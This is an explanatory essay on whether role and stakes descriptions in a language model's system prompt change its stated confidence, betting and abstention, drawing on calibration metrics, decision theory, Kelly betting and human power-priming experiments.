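# How self-descriptions in system prompts affect a language model's calibration and risk-taking

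## Self-descriptions, confidence and how calibration is measured

A system prompt is text that comes before a conversation with a language model and sets the model's role and instructions. The developer or operator of an application usually writes it. It often includes a self-description, which covers what the model is, what it can do or what situation it is in. Developers write these descriptions mainly to shape the tone and quality of the answers. It is less clear whether these descriptions also change the confidence the model expresses or how much risk it takes.

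Suppose a model takes the same quiz three times, once with the system prompt "You are a world-class expert", once with "You are a layperson", and once with "This is only a game, nothing depends on it". Four things could change: the probability the model gives of being right, the amount it bets if the quiz allows bets, how often it declines to answer (abstention), and how many questions it gets right. It matters which of these changes. If the word "expert" raised accuracy from 60% to 80%, a matching rise in confidence would be justified, but if only confidence rose, people who relied on it would act on more wrong answers.

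Developers commonly put self-descriptions in system prompts. *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's guide for developers who use its Claude models, recommends setting a role there, such as "You are a helpful coding assistant specializing in Python". In the 2025 version, Anthropic went further, writing that the right role could turn Claude into a "virtual domain expert" and listing better accuracy among the benefits. Models are also designed to give developers' text some authority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which models follow applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. But "you are an expert" is not an instruction, and a model could treat it as a fact to believe, a part to play or a hint about the tone the developer wants.

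### Kinds of self-description

Self-descriptions can concern ability ("You are a world-class expert"), status or wealth ("You are a billionaire investor"), goals ("You want to win this tournament") or stakes ("This is only a game"). A claim about ability is evidence, good or bad, about whether the model's answers are right. Wealth has no bearing on whether the answers are right, but it makes a given loss relatively smaller. A goal changes what counts as a good result, and a statement about stakes changes the consequences of a mistake. A flattering description says the model has high ability, status or success, while a stakes-removing description says that errors or losses have no consequences. Either may be part of a persona, which is a character or role that the prompt assigns to the model.

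A description also differs from an instruction. If a model bets more after reading "take risks", it has followed an instruction, which is little evidence about the effect of self-descriptions. Many experiments mix the two. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) had three models predict whether other models would answer 100 mathematics and logic questions correctly. In one condition, the models received only a request for accurate predictions. In the other, each model received a million units of a fictional currency, placed a bet on every prediction, and read an instruction to "maximize your final LLMCoin balance". Accuracy was 81.5% with the bets and 79.1% without them, a difference that chance could explain (p = .089). Even a large difference could have come from the game, the instruction or the extra work of choosing a stake.

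Goals are hard to classify because "you are an investor who seeks the highest return" is phrased as a description but works much like an instruction. A cleaner experiment would change only the sentence about what the model is and keep the task instructions the same. In its 2025 guide, Anthropic advised developers to put the role in the system prompt and everything else in the user's turn, a layout that would suit this experiment.

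### Ways of reading confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it how likely its answer is to be right. The probability it gives, in words or numbers, is its stated confidence, which papers usually call verbalized confidence. Asking requires no access to the model's internals, so stated confidence is often the only measure available for commercial models.

Researchers who have access to a model's token probabilities can use them to measure confidence. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the model's confidence in answer B. In a variant called P(True), the researcher shows the model its own answer, asks whether the answer is true, and takes the probability of the token "True".

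Measuring confidence by agreement across repeated samples requires only the model's text output. If a model answers the same question ten times and gives "Paris" in seven of them, its confidence in "Paris" is 0.7. Careful versions of this method group the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer.

A fourth way to measure confidence is to have the model place bets. In Todasco's experiment, predictions with a stake of 1,000 coins or less were right 74% of the time, and 168 of the 170 predictions with a stake of 40,000 or more were right. Some of this link between large bets and right answers may reflect late bets, made when the player had more money and information. The average bankroll grew from 1 million coins to 4.3 million before the last round, so a 40,000-coin bet fell from 4% of the money at the start to under 1% near the end. Accuracy also rose over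 the rounds, from 75% to 87%. Stakes are easier to compare as shares of the bankroll. A small stake also doesn't always mean doubt. In the opening round of one run, the model Qwen 3 Max Thinking bet a single coin on every question.

These measures do not always agree. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared three of them on five small Qwen2.5 models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. The models expressed confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice to answer or pass, where a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass scored 0. The number and the label had a rank correlation of only 0.13, and the number and the choice to answer had a correlation of −0.07, which is close to zero. The models gave a number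 of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases but passed in 27% of those, even though answering has a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds.

Stated confidence seems more reliable in larger and newer models. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on 99 trivia questions. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones very well, and much better than agreement among three extra samples did. Agreement did worse because the models sometimes repeated their mistakes. All three extra samples gave the same wrong answer for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. Ghosh and colleagues, who used ten samples, found that agreement worked better than stated confidence. Differences in model size and number of samples probably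 explain much of this disagreement, but the trivia result is weak evidence because it rests on only eight or nine errors per model.

Meyer and colleagues also held each answer fixed and asked for confidence using two other, equivalent wordings of the request. Scores changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. If adding "you are an expert" changes confidence by 0.05, the change could therefore be an effect of rewording alone. A convincing experiment on self-descriptions needs several wordings of each description and a neutral sentence for comparison.

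There is also some doubt about what stated confidence measures. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), the model first gave an answer and its confidence, then chose whether to show the answer to a fictitious user or replace it with "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. If stated confidence reflects commitment, a flattering description might raise it by making the model more willing to commit, without changing any internal estimate of correctness. However, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that stated confidence and token probability each help to predict abstention independently of the other, so stated confidence does not simply reproduce token probability.

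### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers to which a model gives 70% confidence, 70% should be right. The usual measure of its absence is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

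ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and n is the total number of answers.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a model that always states its average accuracy is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in telling good answers from bad. Confidence also needs to discriminate, which means separating right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. The common measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

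An invented example shows how the measures can give different results. A model answers ten questions and gets six right. The table gives its confidence under a plain prompt and under a flattering prompt that raises each score by ten percentage points, along with the confidence of a model that always gives 60%.

| Answer | Result | Plain prompt | Flattering prompt | Always 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
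| 1 | right | 90% | 100% | 60% |
| 2 | right | 90% | 100% | 60% |
| 3 | right | 90% | 100% | 60% |
| 4 | right | 90% | 100% | 60% |
| 5 | wrong | 90% | 100% | 60% |
| 6 | right | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| 7 | right | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| 8 | wrong | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| 9 | wrong | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| 10 | wrong | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| ECE | | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0 |
| AUROC | | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | | 0.225 | 0.265 | 0.240 |

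Under the plain prompt, four of the five answers given at 90% confidence are right, so confidence exceeds accuracy by 10 points. Two of the five given at 60% are right, a gap of 20 points. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. Discrimination is measured by pairing each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 2. Counting each tie as half, the score is (12 + 5) / 24, or 0.71.

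The flattering prompt raises the ECE to 0.25 but does not change discrimination, because the answers keep the same order when ranked by confidence. Anyone who knew about the shift could undo it by subtracting ten points from each confidence score. A description that pushed every score to 100% would do more damage, because subtraction could not restore the ranking. If a study reports only average confidence or only ECE, readers cannot distinguish these two cases.

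The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better. The model that always gives 60% has the best ECE in the table but a worse Brier score than the plain prompt. Murphy's 1973 decomposition explains why. The Brier score equals a calibration error, minus the resolution (how well confidence separates easy cases from hard ones), plus a term that depends only on overall accuracy. For the plain prompt, that is 0.025 − 0.040 + 0.240 = 0.225.

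The same thing happens with real data. On 842 questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had every signal, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.070 for agreement among samples. But agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score. Stated confidence had a low ECE because its recalibrated values stayed close to the models' average accuracy of 28%.

Two practical problems affect all these figures. ECE depends on how the researcher draws the groups, and Lin and colleagues note that this choice can change which method ranks first. Errors in answer keys or automatic scoring can also make a model look overconfident, because confident correct answers get marked wrong. When Meyer and colleagues checked by hand the answers that automatic scoring had marked wrong, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 86% to 91%, partly because they dropped one disputed question.

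### Three forms of overconfidence

Overconfidence is confidence higher than accuracy, but psychologists have used the word for three different things, which Moore and Healy separated in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008). Overestimation is overrating one's own performance, as when a student who got three questions right believes she got five. Overplacement is an unjustified belief that one did better than others. Overprecision is too much certainty about one's beliefs. For example, ranges that people are 90% sure of may contain the truth much less than 90% of the time.

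To measure all three at once, Moore and Healy had 82 participants take 18 ten-question quizzes that were easy, medium or hard. After each quiz, participants estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant.

| Quiz | Actual score | Believed score | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | −1.36 |

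People overestimated their scores on hard quizzes and underestimated them on easy ones, a pattern known as the hard–easy effect. Overplacement showed the opposite pattern, and on hard quizzes people wrongly thought they had done worse than others. Overprecision did not reverse with difficulty. On average, participants were 90.5% confident in their ranges, which contained the true score 73.1% of the time.

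Moore and Healy explain the reversal without vanity. A quiz taker has a prior expectation, say 5 out of 10, and after the quiz a rough impression of how it went. A sensible estimate lies between them:

estimated score = w × prior expectation + (1 − w) × impression

With w at 0.2 and an impression of 1, the estimate is 1.8, which is too high if the impression was accurate. People know even less about others than about themselves, so their estimates of others stay even closer to 5, and on a hard quiz they conclude that others did better. The theory does not explain overprecision, but it suggests that a self-description such as "you are an expert" could act by raising the prior expectation.

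Most experiments on models ask for confidence one answer at a time, which makes it hard to separate overestimation from overprecision, because being too sure that a particular answer is right is both. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, followed the design of human studies more closely and asked models how many of ten questions they had answered correctly, or could answer correctly. They report a hard–easy effect in models, weaker than in people because the models' confidence responds less to difficulty. But their figures for GPT-4o show only overconfidence on hard questions, without the underconfidence on easy ones. When it answered ten questions and then estimated its score, it expected 71% on expert-level physics and got 41%, and on high-school biology it expected 99.7% and got 94.8%. Its confidence exceeded its accuracy on all nine sets of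 questions.

On expert-level chemistry, GPT-4o's ECE also depended on the question format. It was 57 points when Xu and colleagues used repeated sampling and 16 when they asked for an estimate without asking for answers. Difficulty and question format can therefore produce large gaps between confidence and accuracy even without a self-description in the prompt. A gap under an expert prompt is weak evidence that the prompt caused it unless the model has also been tested on the same questions, in the same format, under a plain prompt.

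## What a self-description should change in a rational decision-maker

Comparing answers under two prompts can show that a self-description changed them, but some changes would be sensible. We can use decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, to judge a change by comparing it with what someone with consistent beliefs, aiming for the best expected result, would do after reading the same description. That depends on whether the description is evidence about ability, a change in payoffs or a request to play a character.

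"You are a world-class chemist" could be evidence. A decision-maker who trusts this description learns that its chemistry answers are right more often than it had assumed, so it should become more confident in them, and therefore bet more and abstain less. "Nothing depends on this" is about payoffs, so it may be a good reason to bet more or to guess, but it has no bearing on whether an answer is right.

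The idea of treating a self-description as a request to play a character comes from the view that language models simulate characters. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a model learns to simulate many characters in early training, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which users normally talk to. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) gave an earlier version of this view, in which the model produces a distribution of characters and narrows it as the conversation goes on. On this view, "You are a world-class chemist" makes the model more likely to continue as such a chemist would. World-class chemists tend to sound confident and be right, but on a question beyond its knowledge, the model can copy only the confidence. If the model plays a layperson faithfully, it might also make a layperson's mistakes.

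| How the description acts | Confidence | Bets and abstention | Accuracy on the same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence about ability | Moves as far as the description is credible | Follow confidence | No change from the evidence itself |
| Change in payoffs | No change | Bolder if losses matter less | No change, unless effort changes |
| Request to play a character | Matches the character's | Match the character's | Can fall with a weak character; cannot exceed what the model is able to do |

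Small changes to the wording could help tell these explanations apart. If the self-description works as evidence, adding that it was chosen by coin toss should cancel its effect. If it works through payoffs, the model's bets should change but its stated probabilities should not. If it works through role-play, temperament should matter as well as ability, so a model described as "a brilliant but timid chemist" should sound less sure than one described as "a brash student". Stated confidence alone cannot show which explanation is right, and a later section covers attempts to separate role-play from changed belief inside the model.

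### When to answer

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points and abstaining earns 0. For someone whose confidence is c, the expected score from answering is

c × 1 − (1 − c) × λ = c(1 + λ) − λ

This is at least zero when c ≥ λ/(1 + λ), so that fraction is the threshold for answering. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives the same rule but finds that models barely follow it.

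With λ = 4, the threshold is 0.8. A model that is right 70% of the time on some type of question abstains and scores 0 if its confidence is also 0.7. If a flattering description inflates its confidence to 0.9, it answers, because its expected score at that confidence is 0.9 − 0.1 × 4 = +0.5 points per question. Its actual average is 0.7 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5.

The same inflation can be harmless under other penalties. With λ = 1 the threshold is 0.5, and the model should answer at either level of confidence, for an average of 0.4 points. At λ = 4, adding 0.2 to every confidence score changes the decision only when the true chance is between 0.6 and 0.8. An experiment with a single penalty could therefore miss a large rise in confidence or make a small one look disastrous, and varying the penalty avoids this.

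The rule also gives the penalty for a chosen confidence threshold. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes that tests state a threshold t in the prompt or system message and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. A threshold of 0.75 requires a penalty of 3 points, and 0.9 requires 9.

### How much to bet

Betting requires a decision about size as well as a yes or no. The standard rule comes from Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, who imagined a gambler receiving results over a private but unreliable wire while bookmakers still accepted bets at the original odds. At even odds, a winning bet gains the stake and a losing one forfeits it. If the gambler stakes a share f of the bankroll each time, every win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + f and every loss by 1 − f. With a chance p of winning, the average growth of the logarithm of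 the bankroll is

g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

Growth is highest where the slope is zero, at p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f). Solving for f gives the Kelly stake:

f = 2p − 1

When p is 0.7, the best stake is 40% of the bankroll. The table shows what happens to gamblers who all win 70% of their bets but apply the formula to different beliefs about their chances.

| Believed chance | Stake | Log growth per bet | Bankroll after 70 wins and 30 losses, starting from 1 |
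|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 20% | +0.061 | about 430 |
| 0.7 | 40% | +0.082 | about 3,700 |
| 0.8 | 60% | +0.054 | about 220 |
| 0.9 | 80% | −0.071 | about 0.0008 |

A gambler who believes the chance of winning is 0.9 loses almost everything despite having a real advantage on every bet. The bankroll shrinks over time once the believed chance passes about 0.86. Underconfidence does much less harm here, since a gambler who believes the chance is 0.5 never bets and so keeps the bankroll without growing it.

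*Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) approximates growth when the gambler's advantage is small. If the true chance of winning is 0.5 + δ and the gambler stakes a share a of their money, growth is roughly 2aδ − a²/2. A gambler who overestimates the chance by ξ stakes 2(δ + ξ), which gives growth of about 2(δ² − ξ²). The lost growth rises with the square of the error, and an error as large as the advantage wipes out all growth. In the worked example δ and ξ are both 0.2, so the approximation gives zero growth, but the exact figure is negative because the advantage is not small.

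Average winnings can hide this damage. The expected bankroll of the gambler who stakes 80% grows by 32% per bet, twice the 16% for the gambler who stakes 40%, because a few extremely lucky runs pull up the average. Kelly noted that staking everything every time maximises the expected bankroll, even though the gambler eventually goes broke with probability one. Studies of language models' betting should therefore report the median and the number of bankruptcies as well as the mean, because the mean alone could make recklessness look like skill.

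A gambler who is unsure of their own estimate has reason to bet less than the Kelly formula gives. *The Kelly Criterion And Utility Function Optimisation For Stochastic Binary Games* (2025) recommends staking only a fraction of the Kelly amount in case the gambler has overestimated the advantage, and *Optimal Betting* (2025) warns that estimation errors can lead to over-betting and ruin. This caution makes it harder to infer confidence from stakes. A 40% stake could come from a gambler who believes 0.7 and follows the formula, or from one who believes 0.9 and stakes half the Kelly amount.

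Describing a model as wealthy can also raise its stake without changing its beliefs. Suppose a model has 1,000 coins in a betting game and is told in its prompt that it owns another million. Forty percent of its total wealth is about 400,000 coins, so if the outside money is real and the game is one part of a larger series of bets, staking all 1,000 is sensible at p = 0.7. If the model had nothing else, repeatedly staking everything would eventually ruin it. "You are a billionaire investor" could therefore produce larger bets without overconfidence.

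### What happens when stakes disappear

If wrong answers no longer lose points, λ and the threshold both fall to 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that under right-or-wrong grading, where an abstention scores the same as a mistake, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. The model with a 70% chance of being right should abstain at λ = 4 and answer at λ = 0, but it should report 70% confidence in both cases.

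Kelly gives a similar example for bets. A gambler who may stake one dollar a week and cannot reinvest the winnings should put the whole dollar on the event with the highest expected return. At even odds, he should stake all of it whether his chance of winning is 51% or 90%. The limit on reinvestment changes how much he should bet, but not the probabilities.

The rational response depends on which payoffs the description removes. "Mistakes cost nothing" keeps the reward for right answers, so guessing is the best policy. "Nothing here matters" removes that reward too, so answering and abstaining are equally good, and decision theory gives no basis for predicting the choice. "This is only a game" could mean either of these, or that only the points matter.

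A description that removes the stakes may also have little effect. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that optimising models for such tests rewards guessing. A model that already answers as if λ were 0 would not change its behaviour when a prompt tells it that errors carry no penalty, and the null result would be little evidence of whether it had understood the prompt.

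A model's accuracy on the questions it answers can change with λ even when its ability stays the same. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of getting each question right in one half of a test and a 50% chance in the other half. With λ = 4 it answers only the easier half and scores 90% on those questions. With λ = 0 it answers everything and scores 70%. To see whether removing stakes makes answers worse, for example by reducing effort, a researcher therefore has to compare accuracy on the same questions. If effort and accuracy do fall, a model that reports its confidence honestly should report less of it.

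Researchers can reward honest probabilities with a proper scoring rule, which gives people their best expected score when they report what they believe. Under the Brier score, which is proper, someone with a 70% chance of being right expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 if they report 70%, and 0.25 if they report 90%. *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a logarithmic score, which is also proper, for four-choice questions. An answer given at 90% confidence gains 55 points if right and loses 87 if wrong. With a true chance of 70%, reporting 90% earns about 12.6 points on average, and reporting 70% earns about 19.3. A rule that adds the stated confidence for a right answer and subtracts it for a wrong one is not proper, because anyone whose chance of being right is above 50% does best by claiming 100%.

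Under a proper scoring rule, multiplying every score by ten or by a tenth does not change which confidence is best to report. If the multiplier is zero, the rule rewards neither honesty nor exaggeration. So if a model's stated confidence changes after it reads that nothing is at stake, payoffs alone do not justify the change. A change in effort might justify it, and role-play might explain it.

### Shifting confidence and improving it

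The same standard applies to humble descriptions, which can appear to improve calibration without adding any information. In the invented ten-question quiz, a model under a plain prompt gave five answers at 90% confidence and got four right, then gave five at 60% and got two right. Suppose "You are a beginner who often makes mistakes" lowers the model's confidence in every answer by 15 points, and a harsher version lowers it by 35.

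| | Plain | Humble | Very humble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the two groups | 90% and 60% | 75% and 45% | 55% and 25% |
| ECE | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Brier score | 0.225 | 0.203 | 0.243 |
| Points at λ = 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The humble prompt cuts ECE by two thirds, but the model's confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones any better than before. ECE falls because the prompt lowers confidence by a fixed amount that happened to suit this model on this quiz. The very humble prompt lowers it too far, and even the humble prompt would worsen calibration on easy questions where the model was already underconfident.

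Still, a shift can have practical value. At λ = 1 the threshold is 50%, so the plain model answers all ten questions and earns 6 − 4 = 2 points. Both humble versions skip the weaker group and earn 4 − 1 = 3. No uniform shift can earn more than 3, because none separates right answers from wrong ones within a group. A model that could separate them would earn 6.

Fang and colleagues report a case in which calibration improved while discrimination got worse. Each model in their experiment played 50 rounds of a game that scored its confidence, then read a record of its own results before each new question. For OpenAI's o3-mini, the record lowered calibration error (ECE) from 0.101 to 0.080 while accuracy stayed at 87.1%, but AUROC, which measures discrimination, fell from 0.720 to 0.684. Google's Gemma-3-27B improved on both measures, with ECE falling from 0.452 to 0.412 and AUROC rising from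 0.558 to 0.651. Because ECE improved for both models, it would not reveal on its own that o3-mini's discrimination got worse.

### Whether flattery counts as evidence

A defender of flattering descriptions could say that the rise in confidence is reasonable, because a developer who calls the model an expert presumably knows something about it.

Philosophers call this kind of information higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well someone is reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes a pilot, Aisha, who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her instruments strongly support this conclusion. Then she notices that she is flying high enough for lack of oxygen to impair her reasoning without her feeling it, and that pilots at this altitude get such calculations right only half the time. Many philosophers think that her confidence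 should fall towards 50%, because confidence should match expected reliability. By the same reasoning, evidence that someone is more reliable than they thought should be able to raise their confidence.

Other philosophers deny that evidence about the reliability of someone's reasoning should change their confidence in its conclusion. Some hold that Aisha should stay confident about the fuel while doubting her reasoning, and others that she should dismiss the worry. On either view, a compliment gives a model no reason to be surer of a particular answer. The defence of flattery therefore depends on the principle that confidence should match expected reliability, and under that principle a compliment justifies more confidence only to the extent that it raises expected reliability.

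A self-description should change a decision-maker's confidence only if its source is informative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* contrasts a doctor who learns that she has not slept for 36 hours with someone who hears from a smirking practical joker that he has swallowed a hallucinogen. The doctor should recheck her diagnosis, but the joker's victim may carry on as before. A system prompt can resemble either source. Suppose half of all models are strong at chemistry and answer 90% of questions correctly, while the rest answer 60% correctly. A model with no information about which group it belongs to should be 75% confident. If developers write "expert" in the prompts of 80% of the strong models and 40% of the others, two thirds of the models described as experts are strong, so a model with that description should be 80% confident. If developers write "expert"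 for every model, confidence should stay at 75%.

In that example, the description justifies more confidence only because the models that receive it are more accurate. A controlled experiment removes this link by giving the same model both prompts. Higher confidence is then warranted only if the description itself improves the answers, perhaps by prompting more careful work. If confidence rises by ten points and accuracy by two, at least eight points of the rise are unwarranted for a model that was calibrated beforehand. This wouldn't prove that the model was irrational, since a reasonable person can also believe a false compliment, but the description would still have made the model's confidence less reliable for its users.

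Even a true compliment has limited use. Higher-order evidence usually applies equally to all of a person's conclusions, as lack of oxygen would affect any calculation Aisha made at that height. "You are an expert" is just as general, so it may justify raising confidence in every answer, but it gives no reason to trust one answer more than another. An accurate description such as "You are reliable on organic chemistry and weak on spectroscopy" could improve discrimination between right and wrong answers, but its writer would first have to test the model against an answer key.

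## Experiments on people: feeling powerful, and playing for nothing

Since the early 2000s, psychologists have tested whether recalling a time when they were in charge makes people surer of a guess about something unrelated, such as an American university's tuition fees, and willing to bet more on it. Recalling it should have neither effect, because the memory is no evidence about the fees. These experiments are the closest human counterpart to putting a flattering description before a quiz in a model's prompt, although people know their own memories are true, while a description may be false.

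Other researchers have varied what people stand to lose. Some compare real payments with imaginary ones, and others let people gamble with money they have just won. These experiments are the nearest human equivalent of telling a model that it has nothing at stake.

### The recall task

Psychologists usually define power as control over resources that other people value, but most of their experiments give participants no such control. They rely instead on priming, which means exposing people to a cue or task to influence a later judgment. The usual task dates from a 2003 study by Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee, and a typical experiment has four steps:

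1. The researchers assign participants to groups at random.
2. One group writes about a time when they had power over someone else. Another writes about a time when someone had power over them. If there is a control group, its members write about something neutral, such as their recent meals.
3. After a few minutes of writing, participants may rate how powerful they felt.
4. They answer questions, say how confident they are or place bets.

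In theory, remembering having power brings back the feelings and habits that go with it, and these carry over into the next task. *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* (Lammers, Dubois and colleagues, 2017) describes one of the 2003 experiments, in which people who had recalled having power were more likely to move a fan that was blowing cold air in their faces.

Some researchers assign people to play a manager or a subordinate instead, or ask them to imagine holding such a position. A few give them real control over what others receive. With any of these methods, a control group makes the result much easier to interpret, because a difference in confidence between high-power and low-power groups could mean that power raised confidence or that powerlessness lowered it.

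### Confidence, bets and advice

In *Power and overconfident decision-making*, Fast, Sivanathan and colleagues (2012) report five experiments in which power led people to make overconfident decisions and lose money. The first three used the recall task, the fourth measured how much power people had at work, and the fifth assigned them to high-power or low-power roles.

The university's press release, *Does power cloud one's ability to make good decisions?* (2012), describes one of the recall experiments. After the writing task, participants answered six factual questions, set a bound on how well they thought they had done, and bet money on their knowledge. Those who had recalled having power lost money, while the others bet more cautiously and did not. Fast described the effect as overprecision, or excessive certainty.

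The third experiment tested what connects the prime to overconfidence. In a mediation analysis, participants' sense of power statistically accounted for the link, but their mood did not. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison because the researchers assigned the writing task at random but only measured how powerful people felt.

The fifth experiment gives better evidence about the cause, because it varied people's sense of competence directly. Participants took high-power or low-power roles and answered questions that supposedly measured their aptitude for leadership. A computer then gave each of them a random score, from "poor" to "excellent", and told those with low scores that they might be less competent than others. When participants bet on six trivia questions, those in high-power roles again lost more money, unless they had received a low score. False feedback about their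 aptitude for leadership thus changed how people bet, although it had nothing to do with how much trivia they knew.

In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, participants predicted the roll of a die and chose whether to roll it themselves or let someone else do it. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2008), everyone in the high-power group chose to roll, compared with 58% of the low-power group. Participants lost nothing by rolling and could not affect the odds, so the result is evidence of an illusion of control but not of harmful overconfidence.

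In the third study of *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011), 254 adults looked at photographs of three jars of coins and estimated the value of the contents. They then did the writing task, rated their confidence in their estimates, saw another person's estimates and gave final answers. Because the writing task came after the original estimates, it could not have improved them, so any effect it had on confidence in them did not come from greater accuracy.

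See and colleagues measured advice-taking by how far people moved towards the adviser:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (adviser's answer − first answer)

Someone who first guesses $20, sees advice of $40 and settles on $25 has given the advice a weight of 0.25. The fourth study used the same method with 126 students, who estimated tuition fees at seven universities. It had no control group.

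| Study | Group | Confidence in first answers | Weight on advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin jars | Low power | 3.90 | 0.28 |
| Coin jars | Control | 3.96 | 0.26 |
| Coin jars | High power | 4.32 | 0.19 |
| Tuition fees | Low power | 3.18 | 0.25 |
| Tuition fees | High power | 3.78 | 0.19 |

In the coin study, the control group was close to the low-power group, which suggests that recalling power raised confidence rather than that recalling powerlessness lowered it. But the effect was small. The difference between high and low power accounted for about 3% of the variation in confidence, and the difference between the high-power and control groups was barely statistically significant (p = .048).

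Ignoring advice was bound to reduce accuracy in the coin study, because the adviser was always right to the nearest dollar. In the tuition study, the advice came from earlier students' real answers, which varied in quality. The high-power group's final estimates were off by $10,015 on average and the low-power group's by $8,748. See and colleagues conclude that power made people less accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = .086). There is therefore better evidence that power raises confidence than that it makes final answers worse.

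Confidence also explains only part of the drop in advice-taking. When See and colleagues included confidence in their statistical models, the standardised effect of power on advice-taking shrank from −0.16 to −0.14 in the coin study and from −0.21 to −0.11 in the tuition study. Some people may take less advice after recalling power for reasons that have little to do with how sure they are.

Two further studies by See and colleagues measured power without manipulating it. In a survey of 208 incoming business students, those who reported more power at work also reported more confidence, and their co-workers rated them as slightly less open to advice. A laboratory task with 63 undergraduates had a similar result. These studies are closer to ordinary life, but the results may also reflect confident people being better at gaining power.

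### Narcissism and failures to find the effect

Macenczak, Campbell, Henley and Campbell (2016) used the recall task with a more conventional measure of calibration, as the Association for Psychological Science describes in *Why Narcissistic Leaders Are Prone to Overconfidence*. Participants answered 15 hard two-option trivia questions, such as whether the Mississippi or the Yangtze is longer. They rated their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%, then estimated their own score and other people's.

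In two studies that added the recall task, the power prime had no significant effect on overconfidence, but narcissism, measured by questionnaire, did predict it. A further study recruited 250 people who had rated themselves at least 4 out of 7 on the statement "I am a narcissist". In this group, the prime increased overconfidence among the highly narcissistic. The prime may work mainly on people who already think highly of themselves, but that conclusion rests largely on one sample selected for narcissism.

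Campbell, Goodie and Foster (2004), in *Narcissism, Confidence, and Risk Attitude*, offered people bets on their own answers that were fair if their stated confidence was accurate. At 90% confidence, for example, a bet might win 10 points for a right answer and lose 90 for a wrong one. Someone who claims 90% confidence but is right 75% of the time would lose 15 points per bet on average. Narcissists lost more points than others, partly because they were more overconfident and partly because they were more willing to bet. A power prime could cause losses in either way, so losses alone do not measure overconfidence.

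Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) used imagined situations instead of memories in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*. In their first study, 163 people, mostly students, imagined either choosing a flatmate for a large apartment or urgently needing a room in an unattractive one. They rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood devices or everyday procedures, then explained three of them in writing. Five trained judges rated the explanations on the same scale.

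For procedures such as tying a tie or cooking pasta, the high-power group rated their understanding at 4.43, while judges rated their explanations at 3.88. The low-power group rated theirs at 4.24, and the judges gave their explanations 4.20. Körner and colleagues treat the larger gap in the high-power group as overconfidence. However, the high-power group's own ratings were only 0.19 points higher than the low-power group's, while the judges' ratings of their explanations were 0.32 points lower. For procedures, more than half of the apparent overconfidence therefore came from worse explanations, and for devices such as zips and sewing machines, nearly all of it did. The researchers also had not specified the comparison with the judges in advance.

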